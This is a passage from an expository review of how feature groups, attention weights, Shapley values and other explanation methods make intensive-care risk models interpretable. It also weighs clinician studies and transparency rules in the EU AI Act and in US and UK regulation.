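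$$g_t = \sum_k \alpha_{t,k}\, g'_{t,k}, \qquad \alpha_{t,k} = \frac{\exp(s_{t,k})}{\sum_l \exp(s_{t,l})} .$$

Kuznetsova and colleagues examined these weights in a model that predicts respiratory failure from organ-system groups. The lung group had "very high importance" when the weights were averaged over all test patients and time steps. Within that group, the weights were highest for the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled air and for oxygen saturation. In the model that predicts circulatory failure, the groups for circulation and blood had the highest weights.

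These results are sensible but not surprising. Respiratory failure means a low ratio of arterial to inhaled oxygen, so one of the two top features is part of the definition. The blood group contains lactate, which is part of the definition of circulatory failure. An average over all patients also can't explain why one patient has a higher risk than another. For individual patients, Kuznetsova and colleagues plotted the weights over time. The lung group's weight was high on admission, evened out with the others, and rose again as failure approached. They concede that attention may not be a perfect explanation, but suggest that it can direct clinicians to the areas that need the most care.

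Sergeev and colleagues looked at the weights of their fuzzy K-means model for circulatory failure in three randomly selected patients. In all three, the group they call "dynamic shock and inflammation" ranked first, the large mixed group near the bottom, and the neurological group last. They take this to mean that the model gives more weight to signs of a patient "crashing", but they urge caution because this model predicts less well than their others.

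The list of groups gives a better reason for caution about treating the weights as a measure of importance. The mixed group has a low weight, but it contains mean arterial pressure and norepinephrine, which are both part of the definition of circulatory failure. The group may matter little to the model, which may get its information about blood pressure from the systolic reading in the top group. But the mixed group could also matter a great deal despite its low weight.

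A group with a low weight can account for more of the difference between patients' predictions than a group with a high weight. Suppose one group has a weight of 0.6 and an output of 1 for every patient, so it always contributes 0.6. Another has a weight of 0.1, but its output ranges from 0 to 20, so it contributes between 0 and 2. Of these two groups, only the second makes patients' predictions differ. The weights are also never negative, so they cannot show whether a group raised or lowered the risk.

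### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have argued about this since 2019, mostly using models that classify text, where attention gives each word or sentence a weight. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the weights agree with other measures of importance. One was the gradient, which shows how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the input. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With a recurrent network, which reads words in sequence, the average correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset. With a model that processed each word separately, it was between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect that a recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into each word's vector, so a weight on one word no longer refers to that word alone.

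They also searched for alternative weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. For many texts, they found weights that emphasized entirely different words. One exception was recognizing diabetes in MIMIC-III discharge summaries. Changing those weights changed the predictions for patients with diabetes, probably because a few words are enough to reveal the diagnosis.

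Such alternatives exist when two groups' networks output the same vector, because only the sum of their weights then affects the result. Weights of 0.7 and 0.1, for example, are equivalent to 0.1 and 0.7. Even when all outputs differ, only four of five weights that add up to 1 can be chosen freely, and a single risk estimate fixes only one of those four.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed the items with the highest attention weights and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1. In models that weight sentences, removing the top sentence left the classification unchanged for about 85 to 91% of texts. They then removed items one at a time until the classification changed. This usually took fewer removals when they ranked items by attention weight than when they removed them in random order, but ranking by gradients often took fewer still. They concluded that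 attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights by hand, separately for each text. A model computes these weights with a component trained alongside its other parts, and might never produce the altered ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to make the same predictions with different weights. This worked on several datasets, but the new weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found.

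Wiegreffe and Pinter also used the weights in a simpler model that reads each word on its own. For diabetes, this model had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.40 with equal weights, 0.50 with weights from a model trained to produce different ones, and 0.75 with the original model's weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether the weights explain a prediction depends on whether people want a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, or a faithful one, which correctly describes what produced the prediction.

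That distinction has lasted, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that looking at attention weights without intervening in the model cannot establish what caused an output. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), two other methods have become standard for Transformers. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights across all layers, and relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards through the network.

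An individual model's attention weights can still pass a test of faithfulness. *CVTA* (2026) set the weights of a time-series model's three most attended variables to zero, and did the same for the three least attended. Removing the least attended variables had almost no effect on the error, and the paper describes the weights as faithful. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

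Group attention has an advantage over attention to words because each group's vector, before aggregation, contains information only from that group's features, much as in the simpler models where Jain and Wallace found better agreement. But Kuznetsova and colleagues' best settings for both failure tasks used two layers of attention, and the second layer receives vectors in which the first has already mixed the groups. The sequence model also makes each prediction depend on earlier time steps, while the attention weights describe only the current one.

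Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest first checking whether a model needs attention at all, by comparing it with one that weights everything equally. Kuznetsova and colleagues' results provide this comparison. For circulatory failure with organ-system groups, attention achieved an AUPRC of 0.406 and plain averaging 0.387, so the attention weights improve the predictions. The evidence that attention helps is weaker for the learned groups, because Sergeev and colleagues' best model for the same task did almost as well with plain averaging.

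The weights should also be similar in models trained from different random starts. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that they can be very unstable, and singled out the MIMIC diabetes notes as an example. Sergeev and colleagues could check for this by comparing the rankings from their three seeds, if the groups are the same in all three.

### Removing whole groups

A more direct test changes a group's input and measures what happens to the prediction. Simply deleting the group would give the model an input unlike any it has seen. One can instead replace the group's entire history with that of another patient at a similar point in the stay, and repeat this with $R$ patients:

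$$\Delta_k(x) = f(x) - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} f\big(x^{(r)}_{G_k},\, x_{\text{rest}}\big) .$$

Here $f$ is the predicted risk, $x^{(r)}_{G_k}$ contains patient $r$'s values for the features in group $k$, and $x_{\text{rest}}$ contains the original patient's other values. A result of 8 percentage points means the original patient's values in group $k$ raise the predicted risk by 8 points compared with typical values. One can measure the group's importance for the whole model by shuffling its histories among all test patients and recording how far the AUPRC falls.

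Changing all the variables in a group together preserves the relationships within it, but the new values may still be impossible in combination with the patient's other features. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an explanation as faithful only if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions and training has also prepared the model for the altered inputs. Replacing random groups in some training examples would meet the second requirement, but might reduce accuracy somewhat.

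The choice of replacement can also affect the result. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, used three versions of the test on intensive-care models. They deleted measurements, replaced them with the variable's median, or replaced them with the same patient's nearest other measurement of that variable. They consider the last version the most realistic, but it measures only how much the prediction depends on the difference between nearby measurements. If a patient's blood pressure has been low for days, the nearest other reading is also low, so the replacement hardly changes the prediction.

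Large groups will usually have larger effects because they contain more features, so random sets of the same size are again the fair comparison.

### Sharing the credit between groups

Replacing one group at a time can miss information that two groups share. Suppose mean arterial pressure is in group A, systolic pressure in group B and lactate in group C. Sergeev and colleagues' fuzzy K-means model for circulatory failure also puts the two pressures in different groups. An invented model predicts a 10% risk for a patient with normal values. The risk rises by 20 percentage points if one or both pressures are low, and by 6 points if lactate is high. A patient with two low pressures and high lactate therefore has a risk of 36%.

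Replacing groups A and B together with normal values lowers the predicted risk by 20 points. Replacing group A alone changes nothing, because the low systolic pressure is still in the model's input, and replacing group B alone changes nothing either. Replacing group C alone lowers the risk by 6 points. A reader who tested only one group at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that lactate explains the prediction and blood pressure is irrelevant.

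Shapley values avoid this error. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the groups are the members, and $v(S)$ is the average prediction when the model receives the patient's real values only for the groups in set $S$. With $K$ groups, the share of group $k$ is

$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \not\ni k} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\big] .$$

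This is the group's average effect over every possible order of revealing the groups to the model. In the example, whichever pressure is revealed first adds 20 points and the other adds nothing, so A and B each receive 10. C receives 6, and the shares add up to 26 points, the difference between 36% and 10%.

Even so, a reader can be misled. Another model might use only the mean pressure and ignore the systolic reading. It would make the same predictions for every patient whose two readings agree, but its explanation would be different:

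| Model | Method | A: mean pressure | B: systolic pressure | C: lactate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses either pressure | Replace one group | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Uses either pressure | Shapley value | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Uses mean pressure only | Replace one group | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| Uses mean pressure only | Shapley value | 20 | 0 | 6 |

The explanation of the second model is faithful, because this model ignores systolic pressure. But a reader would be wrong to infer that systolic pressure is medically unimportant. If B were called "shock" and A "mixed", the reader might also conclude that shock played no part in the prediction. Putting both pressures in one group would solve the problem, since the group would receive 20 points in either model.

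Using only a few groups makes exact Shapley values practical to compute. For 231 separate features, they would require more than $10^{69}$ combinations, but five groups have only 32. With 100 replacement patients, each explanation needs at most 3,200 predictions. The same calculations give the effect of replacing any two groups together, which would show the shared information in the example. This method works for any division of the features, so a hospital could use the physician-checked organ systems instead of learned groups.

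### Explanations that change from one moment to the next

Predictions of circulatory failure add another difficulty because the model makes a new prediction every five minutes. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) applied 14 explanation methods to this task on HiRID. It examined two patients who each stayed a full week and had more than one period of failure.

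Most of the methods explain each prediction separately by scoring every feature at every time step. With 231 features and 2,016 time steps, that makes 465,696 scores per prediction and about 939 million per patient. Yadav and Subbian found no clear way to combine the scores. The scores also changed a lot between two neighbouring time steps, although both patients were already in circulatory failure and their condition should hardly have changed in five minutes. Gradient-based methods gave nearly all the importance to the current time step, so they showed little about how the failure had developed. Changing one value at a time produced scores that looked like random noise.

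Methods designed for time series had other problems. One concentrated its scores on one or two features, and another's scores changed abruptly over time. RETAIN, a model with built-in attention, mostly gave high scores after the failure had begun. Yadav and Subbian preferred two methods whose scores changed smoothly and rose before the failure. Both methods learn a mask that hides parts of the record and keeps those that matter for the prediction.

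Smoothness is weak evidence of a good explanation. One of the preferred methods, DynaMask, rewards smooth masks, so it would produce them even if the model's behaviour were abrupt. A sudden change in the scores can also be correct, for example when a new lactate result arrives. Comparing the scores with the predicted risk would help, since a jump in the scores is more suspicious when the risk stays the same.

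Another of their observations may point to a fault in the model. Some methods that remove or shuffle values assigned importance to measurements taken *after* the prediction. Yadav and Subbian blame the methods, but if a model uses only past data, removing a later value cannot change an earlier prediction. Their model processes the record in segments, so later values in the same segment may have leaked into the prediction. Leakage could also explain why the model's AUPRC was 0.68, compared with 0.35 for a standard Transformer. The methods could also be responsible, for example if they remove a window of values and give every value in it the same score. The published code should show which explanation is correct.

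Yeo and colleagues compared methods numerically by removing the measurements that each method ranked highest and recording the average change in the prediction, so a higher number is better. The table shows results for five models, averaged over three tasks on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. TSR is a gradient-based method for time series, and TI-SAE is Yeo and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Discrete | Discrete, pretrained | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
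|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| TSR | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.071 |
| Attention | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.051 | – | 0.016 |
| DynaMask | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

Attention did better than a random ranking but worse than TSR in all four models for which there is a score. This matches what Serrano and Smith found for text. DynaMask also did worse than TSR in every model, despite its smooth results on HiRID. These tasks call for one prediction per patient, so the methods could rank differently for continuous predictions.

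### Models built to be read by group

Instead of explaining a finished model, researchers can design one that uses only a few groups for each patient. Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2024), in *InterpretCC*, did this with groups that people define in advance. A gating network looks at the input and gives each group a weight $G(x)_i$. Each selected group has its own network $f_i$, and the model adds up their outputs:

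$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} G(x)_i \, f_i(x_{G_i}) .$$

If a group's weight falls below a threshold, the model sets it to zero and skips that group's network. During training, all groups stay active so that every network can learn.

Swamy and colleagues overstate what this design allows when they say it can give explanations of the form "because and only because" the input belongs to certain categories. The gating network sees all the features, so a high heart rate might cause it to select the laboratory group and skip the group that contains heart rate. The explanation would then mention only laboratory values, although a different heart rate would have led to a different prediction. The networks within the groups are also ordinary deep models, so the design shows which groups the model used but not how it used them.

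Choosing groups did not consistently reduce accuracy. In predicting which students would pass an online course, the grouped model did better than an ordinary network in three of four courses and slightly worse in the fourth (72.1% compared with 74.9%). The only medical test used 30 measurements from each of 569 breast tumour samples. The grouped model classified 94.9% correctly, the ordinary network 89.7%, and a version that selects individual features 78.2%. The published scores for the grouped model come from the best of several versions, so they are somewhat optimistic. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a later thesis on the same method, warns that groups with little useful information may reduce accuracy. None of these tests used intensive-care data.

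The breast cancer test also shows how groups can be mislabeled. The dataset contains the average, the standard error and the largest values of ten measurements across many cell nuclei, but Swamy and colleagues describe these three groups as three nuclei. An explanation that named "the second nucleus" would identify the correct part of the model but misdescribe the tissue.

Yeo and colleagues' method, TI-SAE, leaves the original model unchanged, so the model loses no accuracy. TI-SAE is a sparse autoencoder with 1,280 components, which they call concepts. One concept might represent shock that requires vasopressors, for example. Each concept has a short list of variables and up to four time windows in which it is active. A separate network then selects the concepts that matter for each patient's prediction. A concept can therefore be active in one patient and absent in another, unlike a fixed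 feature group.

TI-SAE had the highest score for four of the five models in the table. Part of its lead may come from its training, which rewards selecting concepts whose removal changes the prediction, because the test scores concepts in a similar way. It did poorly on STraTS, whose internal activity doesn't keep the variables separate enough. Training also encourages each concept to stay within one organ system, so the concepts' agreement with medical categories is largely a result of the training.

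One language model named the concepts, and another turned the selected concepts into explanations in plain English. Clinicians generally preferred the reasoning about concepts in these explanations to that in explanations based on a standard gradient method, but rated the two kinds about equally faithful. Without the names, the concepts no longer had a clear advantage. Yeo and colleagues warn that a language model can write a fluent explanation from almost any input.

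They did, however, check whether the concepts reappeared when they retrained the whole procedure. Matching concepts shared 77% of their variables on average. Sergeev and colleagues report no such figure for their feature groups.

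## What transparency requires in clinical use

A developer might call a model transparent because it comes with a list of feature groups, or because each prediction comes with an explanation. A clinician learns quite different things from the list and the explanations. Whether the learned groups support a transparency claim therefore depends on what the claim means, who has to understand the model, and what they need to understand about it.

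### Kinds of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes transparency from post-hoc explanation. Transparency means some understanding of the mechanism by which a model works. A post-hoc explanation gives further information about a finished model, such as a heat map over an X-ray, and may leave the mechanism obscure. Lipton concedes that the division isn't absolute, but it is useful here. The table that assigns features to groups is part of the model's mechanism, while the name "shock" for one of those groups is a post-hoc explanation that a person added.

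Transparency can concern the whole model, its parts or its training algorithm. Lipton calls transparency of the whole model simulatability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input. A shallow decision tree can be simulatable, but the HiRID models are too large, with about 30,000 embedding weights alone. Grouping the features does not reduce that number.

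Decomposability means that people can analyse the model's components separately. The groups come closest to transparency in this sense, because a researcher can study each group's network on its own. But each network is still an ordinary deep model, and the embedding weights have no obvious meaning. Lipton warns that even the weights of a simple linear model can be misleading. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

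The third term, algorithmic transparency, has two meanings in these papers. Lipton applies it to the training algorithm. One can prove that training a linear model reaches a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks. Learned groups make training harder to analyse, because the result also depends on random starting centres and repeated regrouping. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* instead requires that people be able to inspect the mathematical process from input to output. Sergeev and colleagues published their code, so their model largely meets this requirement, as would any deep model with public code and weights.

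### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued that an evaluation should match the contribution a paper claims. They described three levels of evaluation, which differ in how close the test comes to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests a system with real users doing the real task. According to *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), evaluating a diagnostic system this way would mean having doctors make diagnoses with its help and comparing their performance with a reasonable baseline.

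Human-grounded evaluation also involves people but simplifies the task. *Explain To Decide* (2023) lists three examples. In a forced choice, people pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they predict the model's output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change to get a different output. Participants need not be experts. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, 80 psychology students played patients of a simulated diagnostic system, which first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome and weeks later corrected this to coeliac disease. Such a study can show how explanations affect patients' trust, but not how they affect a doctor's decisions.

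Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal measure, such as the number of rules in a model, instead of tests with people. It suits methods at an early stage, but the measure may have little to do with what people understand.

Nearly all the evidence on learned groups comes from tests without people, and most of the scores, such as AUPRC and the silhouette score, do not measure interpretability. Agreement with medical categories would be more relevant, but Sergeev and colleagues did not calculate it. A doctor helped to name the groups, but this was not a human-grounded evaluation because the task had no right or wrong answer. The blinded intruder test would be a human-grounded evaluation, but only of the claim that the groups are coherent.

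Forward simulation would be a better test of whether the groups help people understand the model. Clinicians would see a patient's record and the model's risk estimate, then predict how the estimate would respond to a change, for example whether it would rise if lactate doubled. Some would also see the learned groups, others would see random groups named just as confidently, and the rest would see no groups. If the learned groups reveal how the model works, the clinicians who see them should predict most accurately.

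Doctors can often guess from medical knowledge alone how a sensible model will behave, so the test should include cases in which this model responds unexpectedly. Detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% correct would take about 384 independent answers under each condition, and more if several clinicians answer the same questions.

### What clinicians ask for

In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) surveyed clinicians from intensive care and emergency medicine, the intended users of models of circulatory failure. The clinicians wanted to know which features had driven the prediction for their current patient, how changes over time had contributed to it, and how certain the prediction was. They saw explanations partly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues.

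A list of variable groups meets none of these requests, because it is the same for every patient and contains no measure of certainty. Measuring each group's effect on a prediction would partly meet the first request. But a clinician who learns that "dynamic shock and inflammation" raised a patient's predicted risk by 8 percentage points may still want to know whether the cause was a heart rate of 130 or a laboratory value from last night.

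Some of what clinicians ask for has little to do with the model's mechanism. *Informing clinical assessment by contextualizing post-hoc explanations of risk prediction models* (2023) added information from authoritative medical sources to predictions for patients with type 2 diabetes, because clinicians normally rely on such sources to reason about a patient. The model had not used this information. The added text may be very helpful at the bedside, but it doesn't make the model more transparent, because it could accompany a prediction from any other model.

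Later surveys mostly record opinions. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 97 clinicians rated heat maps as easy to understand and trustworthy. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (2026), each clinician judged one of three written scenarios, assigned by day of birth, including one from intensive care. Studies like these show what clinicians find acceptable but cannot show whether an explanation would have changed what a clinician did.

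In a 2023 experiment, Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. Suggestions from an AI system changed the doses, but adding a simple explanation of which features mattered did not increase their influence. There was also no relation between how useful the doctors said the explanations were and how much the explanations affected their prescriptions. Doctors' opinions of whether a feature group is helpful may be an equally poor guide to how it affects their decisions.

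### What happened when clinicians saw explanations

The best-designed studies of medical images have found that adding explanations to an AI's advice brings little further benefit. The 2026 review rated only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Because the conditions always came in the same order, even that small gain could be due to practice.

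Another of the eight studies randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the model to classify it differently, led to better understanding and more trust and satisfaction than the two alternatives. The participants weren't medical experts, but the result shows that the form of an explanation can matter, which is a reason not to dismiss all explanations because of poor results with heat maps.

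*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a clearer benefit, but its cases included only correct advice. Anything that persuades clinicians to follow correct advice will improve their accuracy, even if they don't understand the advice. The same persuasion would do harm when the advice is wrong, so a test of explanations has to include wrong advice.

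Jabbour and colleagues published such a test in JAMA in 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in the United States written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with chest X-rays, and asked them to judge how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased. One diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over regardless of the X-ray. Half of the clinicians also received heat maps, which for the biased models highlighted irrelevant parts of the image.

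Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points:

| AI advice | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the heat maps, clinicians regained about 2 of the 11 points they had lost to the biased models, but the gain was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit is possible. Still, the heat maps did not come close to reversing the loss, even though they highlighted the wrong places and the clinicians knew how to read an X-ray.

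A list of feature groups would give a clinician even less chance of noticing such a bias, because it doesn't show the size or direction of any effect. A model that gives age too much weight could have the same groups as one that weights age correctly.

Some more recent trials do not separate the effect of explanations from the effect of advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), 50 American physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, proposed a plan, and then worked with an AI system. The trial randomized whether the patient was a white man or a Black woman, so it could test whether advice changes decisions differently for the two patients, but not whether explaining the advice helps.

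### Validation first

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods offer a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. Their main objection is that people have to work out for themselves what an explanation means. A heat map may highlight the part of a chest X-ray that contains signs of pneumonia, but that area also contains the edge of the heart and several blood vessels, and the map does not show which of these the model used. Clinicians will tend to assume that it used whatever they would have used.

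This objection applies at least as much to learned groups. If a group called "shock" has a high attention weight, a doctor is likely to think of low blood pressure, although the model may have responded to a drug dose or to the number of missing values. The name makes such a mismatch harder to notice because it already contains an interpretation.

Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, on patients from the same hospital and from others. Doctors already rely on this kind of evidence for some drugs, such as paracetamol, which they prescribe because trials have shown that it relieves pain, although nobody fully understands how. Ghassemi and colleagues still see a use for explanations during model development, when researchers can look for faults across many predictions and then confirm them by other means.

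Records of a system's results can reveal problems even when no one can see how the system works. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a pilot in which Medicare, the American public insurer, uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinical staff reviewed the rest. The reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not.

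But validation can miss errors that the test data share with the training data. Caruana and colleagues described a well-known example in 2015. Models trained on pneumonia patients had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used such a model to decide which patients to send home, some patients with asthma could have died. Yet the model would have scored well in testing, because the test patients with asthma had also received intensive care. The researchers found the error because one of their models was simple enough to read.

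Validating the model through a trial in actual use would probably have exposed the problem, but only after putting patients at risk. Reading the model was cheaper and safer. Rudin went further in 2019, arguing that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read from the start, rather than opaque models that are explained afterward.

Amann and colleagues took a middle position in 2022, after examining a system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. They argued that the value of an explanation depends on how well researchers have validated the system, who uses it, and what role it plays in the decision. A dispatcher with seconds to act has less use for an explanation than a committee deciding whether to buy the system.

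The asthma rule exposed an error because it showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, which is the wrong direction. If a learned group had contained asthma, respiratory rate and oxygen saturation, a doctor would have found it sensible and named it "respiratory status". Learned groups therefore can't replace validation, and they lack the main advantage that readable models have over validation.

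### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act imposes most of its duties on high-risk systems. An AI system that informs diagnosis or treatment is usually high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. Article 13 requires the provider of such a system to make it transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight. Where applicable, they must also describe any information the system can provide to help explain its output.

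A list of variable groups could help explain how the system works, but it would not help a doctor interpret a risk of 36%. It fits better in the technical documentation, which is meant for authorities rather than clinicians and, under the Act, must describe the system's general logic and main design choices.

Article 13 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. National Law Review lists medical devices among these products. The regulation also allows the European Commission to limit several requirements, including Article 13, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify these cases, so it is uncertain how much of Article 13 will apply to medical software.

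A provider that lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to have the deployer explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article applies to uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment and the triage of emergency patients, but not to medical devices in general. A model that warns intensive-care staff of circulatory failure would therefore normally fall outside Article 86, although one that decides who is treated first in an emergency department could fall within it.

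It is also unclear when this right takes effect. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, duties not addressed by the amendment keep their original dates, which for Article 86 would be August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, so the right would probably have little effect before then. Whichever date applies, a list of variable groups could not satisfy the right.

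### The principles of three medical regulators

In June 2024 the medical-device regulators of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom (the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA) published non-binding joint principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The principles define transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device reaches the people who need it. This information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic (how it reached a result).

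Because of the words "when available", a device can be transparent in the regulators' sense even if nobody can explain its individual predictions, provided that its maker clearly communicates what it is for, how well it works and where it fails. The principles use a separate term, explainability, for the degree to which a person can understand the logic.

A list of groups would provide minor information about the model's development, but it would not show the logic behind a result. The principles also call for information about limitations and gaps in the evidence, so a manufacturer that published learned groups should report how much they change when it retrains the model. A clinician tempted to read medical meaning into the groups would find that more useful than the list.

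### American certification rules

In the United States, another set of rules applies to software that holds patients' records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, runs a voluntary certification programme for it. More than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

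The HTI-1 rule added requirements for predictive tools in this software. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) quotes a definition covering models that "derive relationships from training or example data", which would include an intensive-care risk model. Since January 2025, developers have had to give users access to 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. These cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data, validation, performance and maintenance. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

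ONC has now repealed both requirements in a rule called HTI-5. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the old requirements are still formally in force in early December. ONC had planned to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, but *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it removed 14. The final rule kept the proposed repeal of the AI requirements, often called model cards.

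ONC's reasons included cost and a lack of evidence that the information helped in practice. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* cites the absence of "demonstrated clinical utility". Clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients. But Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the repeal, and some argued that the main readers had always been hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams rather than clinicians. A hospital's AI committee could use the cards to decide whether to adopt a tool and to check later whether it performed as promised. That seems the better argument, since a committee, unlike a doctor on a night shift, has time to read 31 facts.

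Learned groups would have supplied almost none of the information HTI-1 required. They list the model's input variables, which helps a committee that wants to know what data a tool needs, but an alphabetical list would work equally well. After the repeal, hospitals can still require the 31 facts in their contracts. A hospital that buys a model with learned groups could also ask for the results of retraining the model and of replacing each group's values, to determine whether the groups deserve any attention.

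American law exempts some decision-support software from FDA review if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The list of variable groups recovered from the model's weights is the same for every patient, so it cannot be the basis for a recommendation about a particular patient.

### Claims and the evidence they need

Lawmakers and regulators mostly ask for information about a model's purpose, performance and limits, while claims about learned groups concern its inner workings. The table lists what a developer would have to show for each claim and whether the test requires human participants. Evidence for one claim does not establish the next.

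| Claim | Evidence needed | People in the test |
|---|---|---|
| The model processes these variables together | The final table of group members, and code that shows how the model uses it | None |
| Training produced these groups | Groups before and after training from several random starts, compared with groups from untrained weights | None |
| The groups reflect the prediction task | Similar groups from different random starts, which do not appear after training on shuffled outcomes | None |
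| The groups make sense to clinicians | Better results for learned groups than for random groups of the same sizes in a blinded test | Several clinicians, simplified task |
| This group affected this patient's prediction | The change in the prediction when realistic values replace the group's own, compared with random sets of the same size | None |
| The model predicts reliably at this hospital | Validation on the hospital's own patients, and monitoring after introduction | None for validation; staff for monitoring |
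| Showing the groups improves decisions | A randomized comparison of advice with and without the groups, including cases where the advice is wrong | Clinicians, real or realistic decisions |
| Clinicians can understand its decisions | Faithful explanations of individual predictions that enable clinicians to predict how the model will respond to new patients, including when it responds unexpectedly | Clinicians, simplified task first and then real use |
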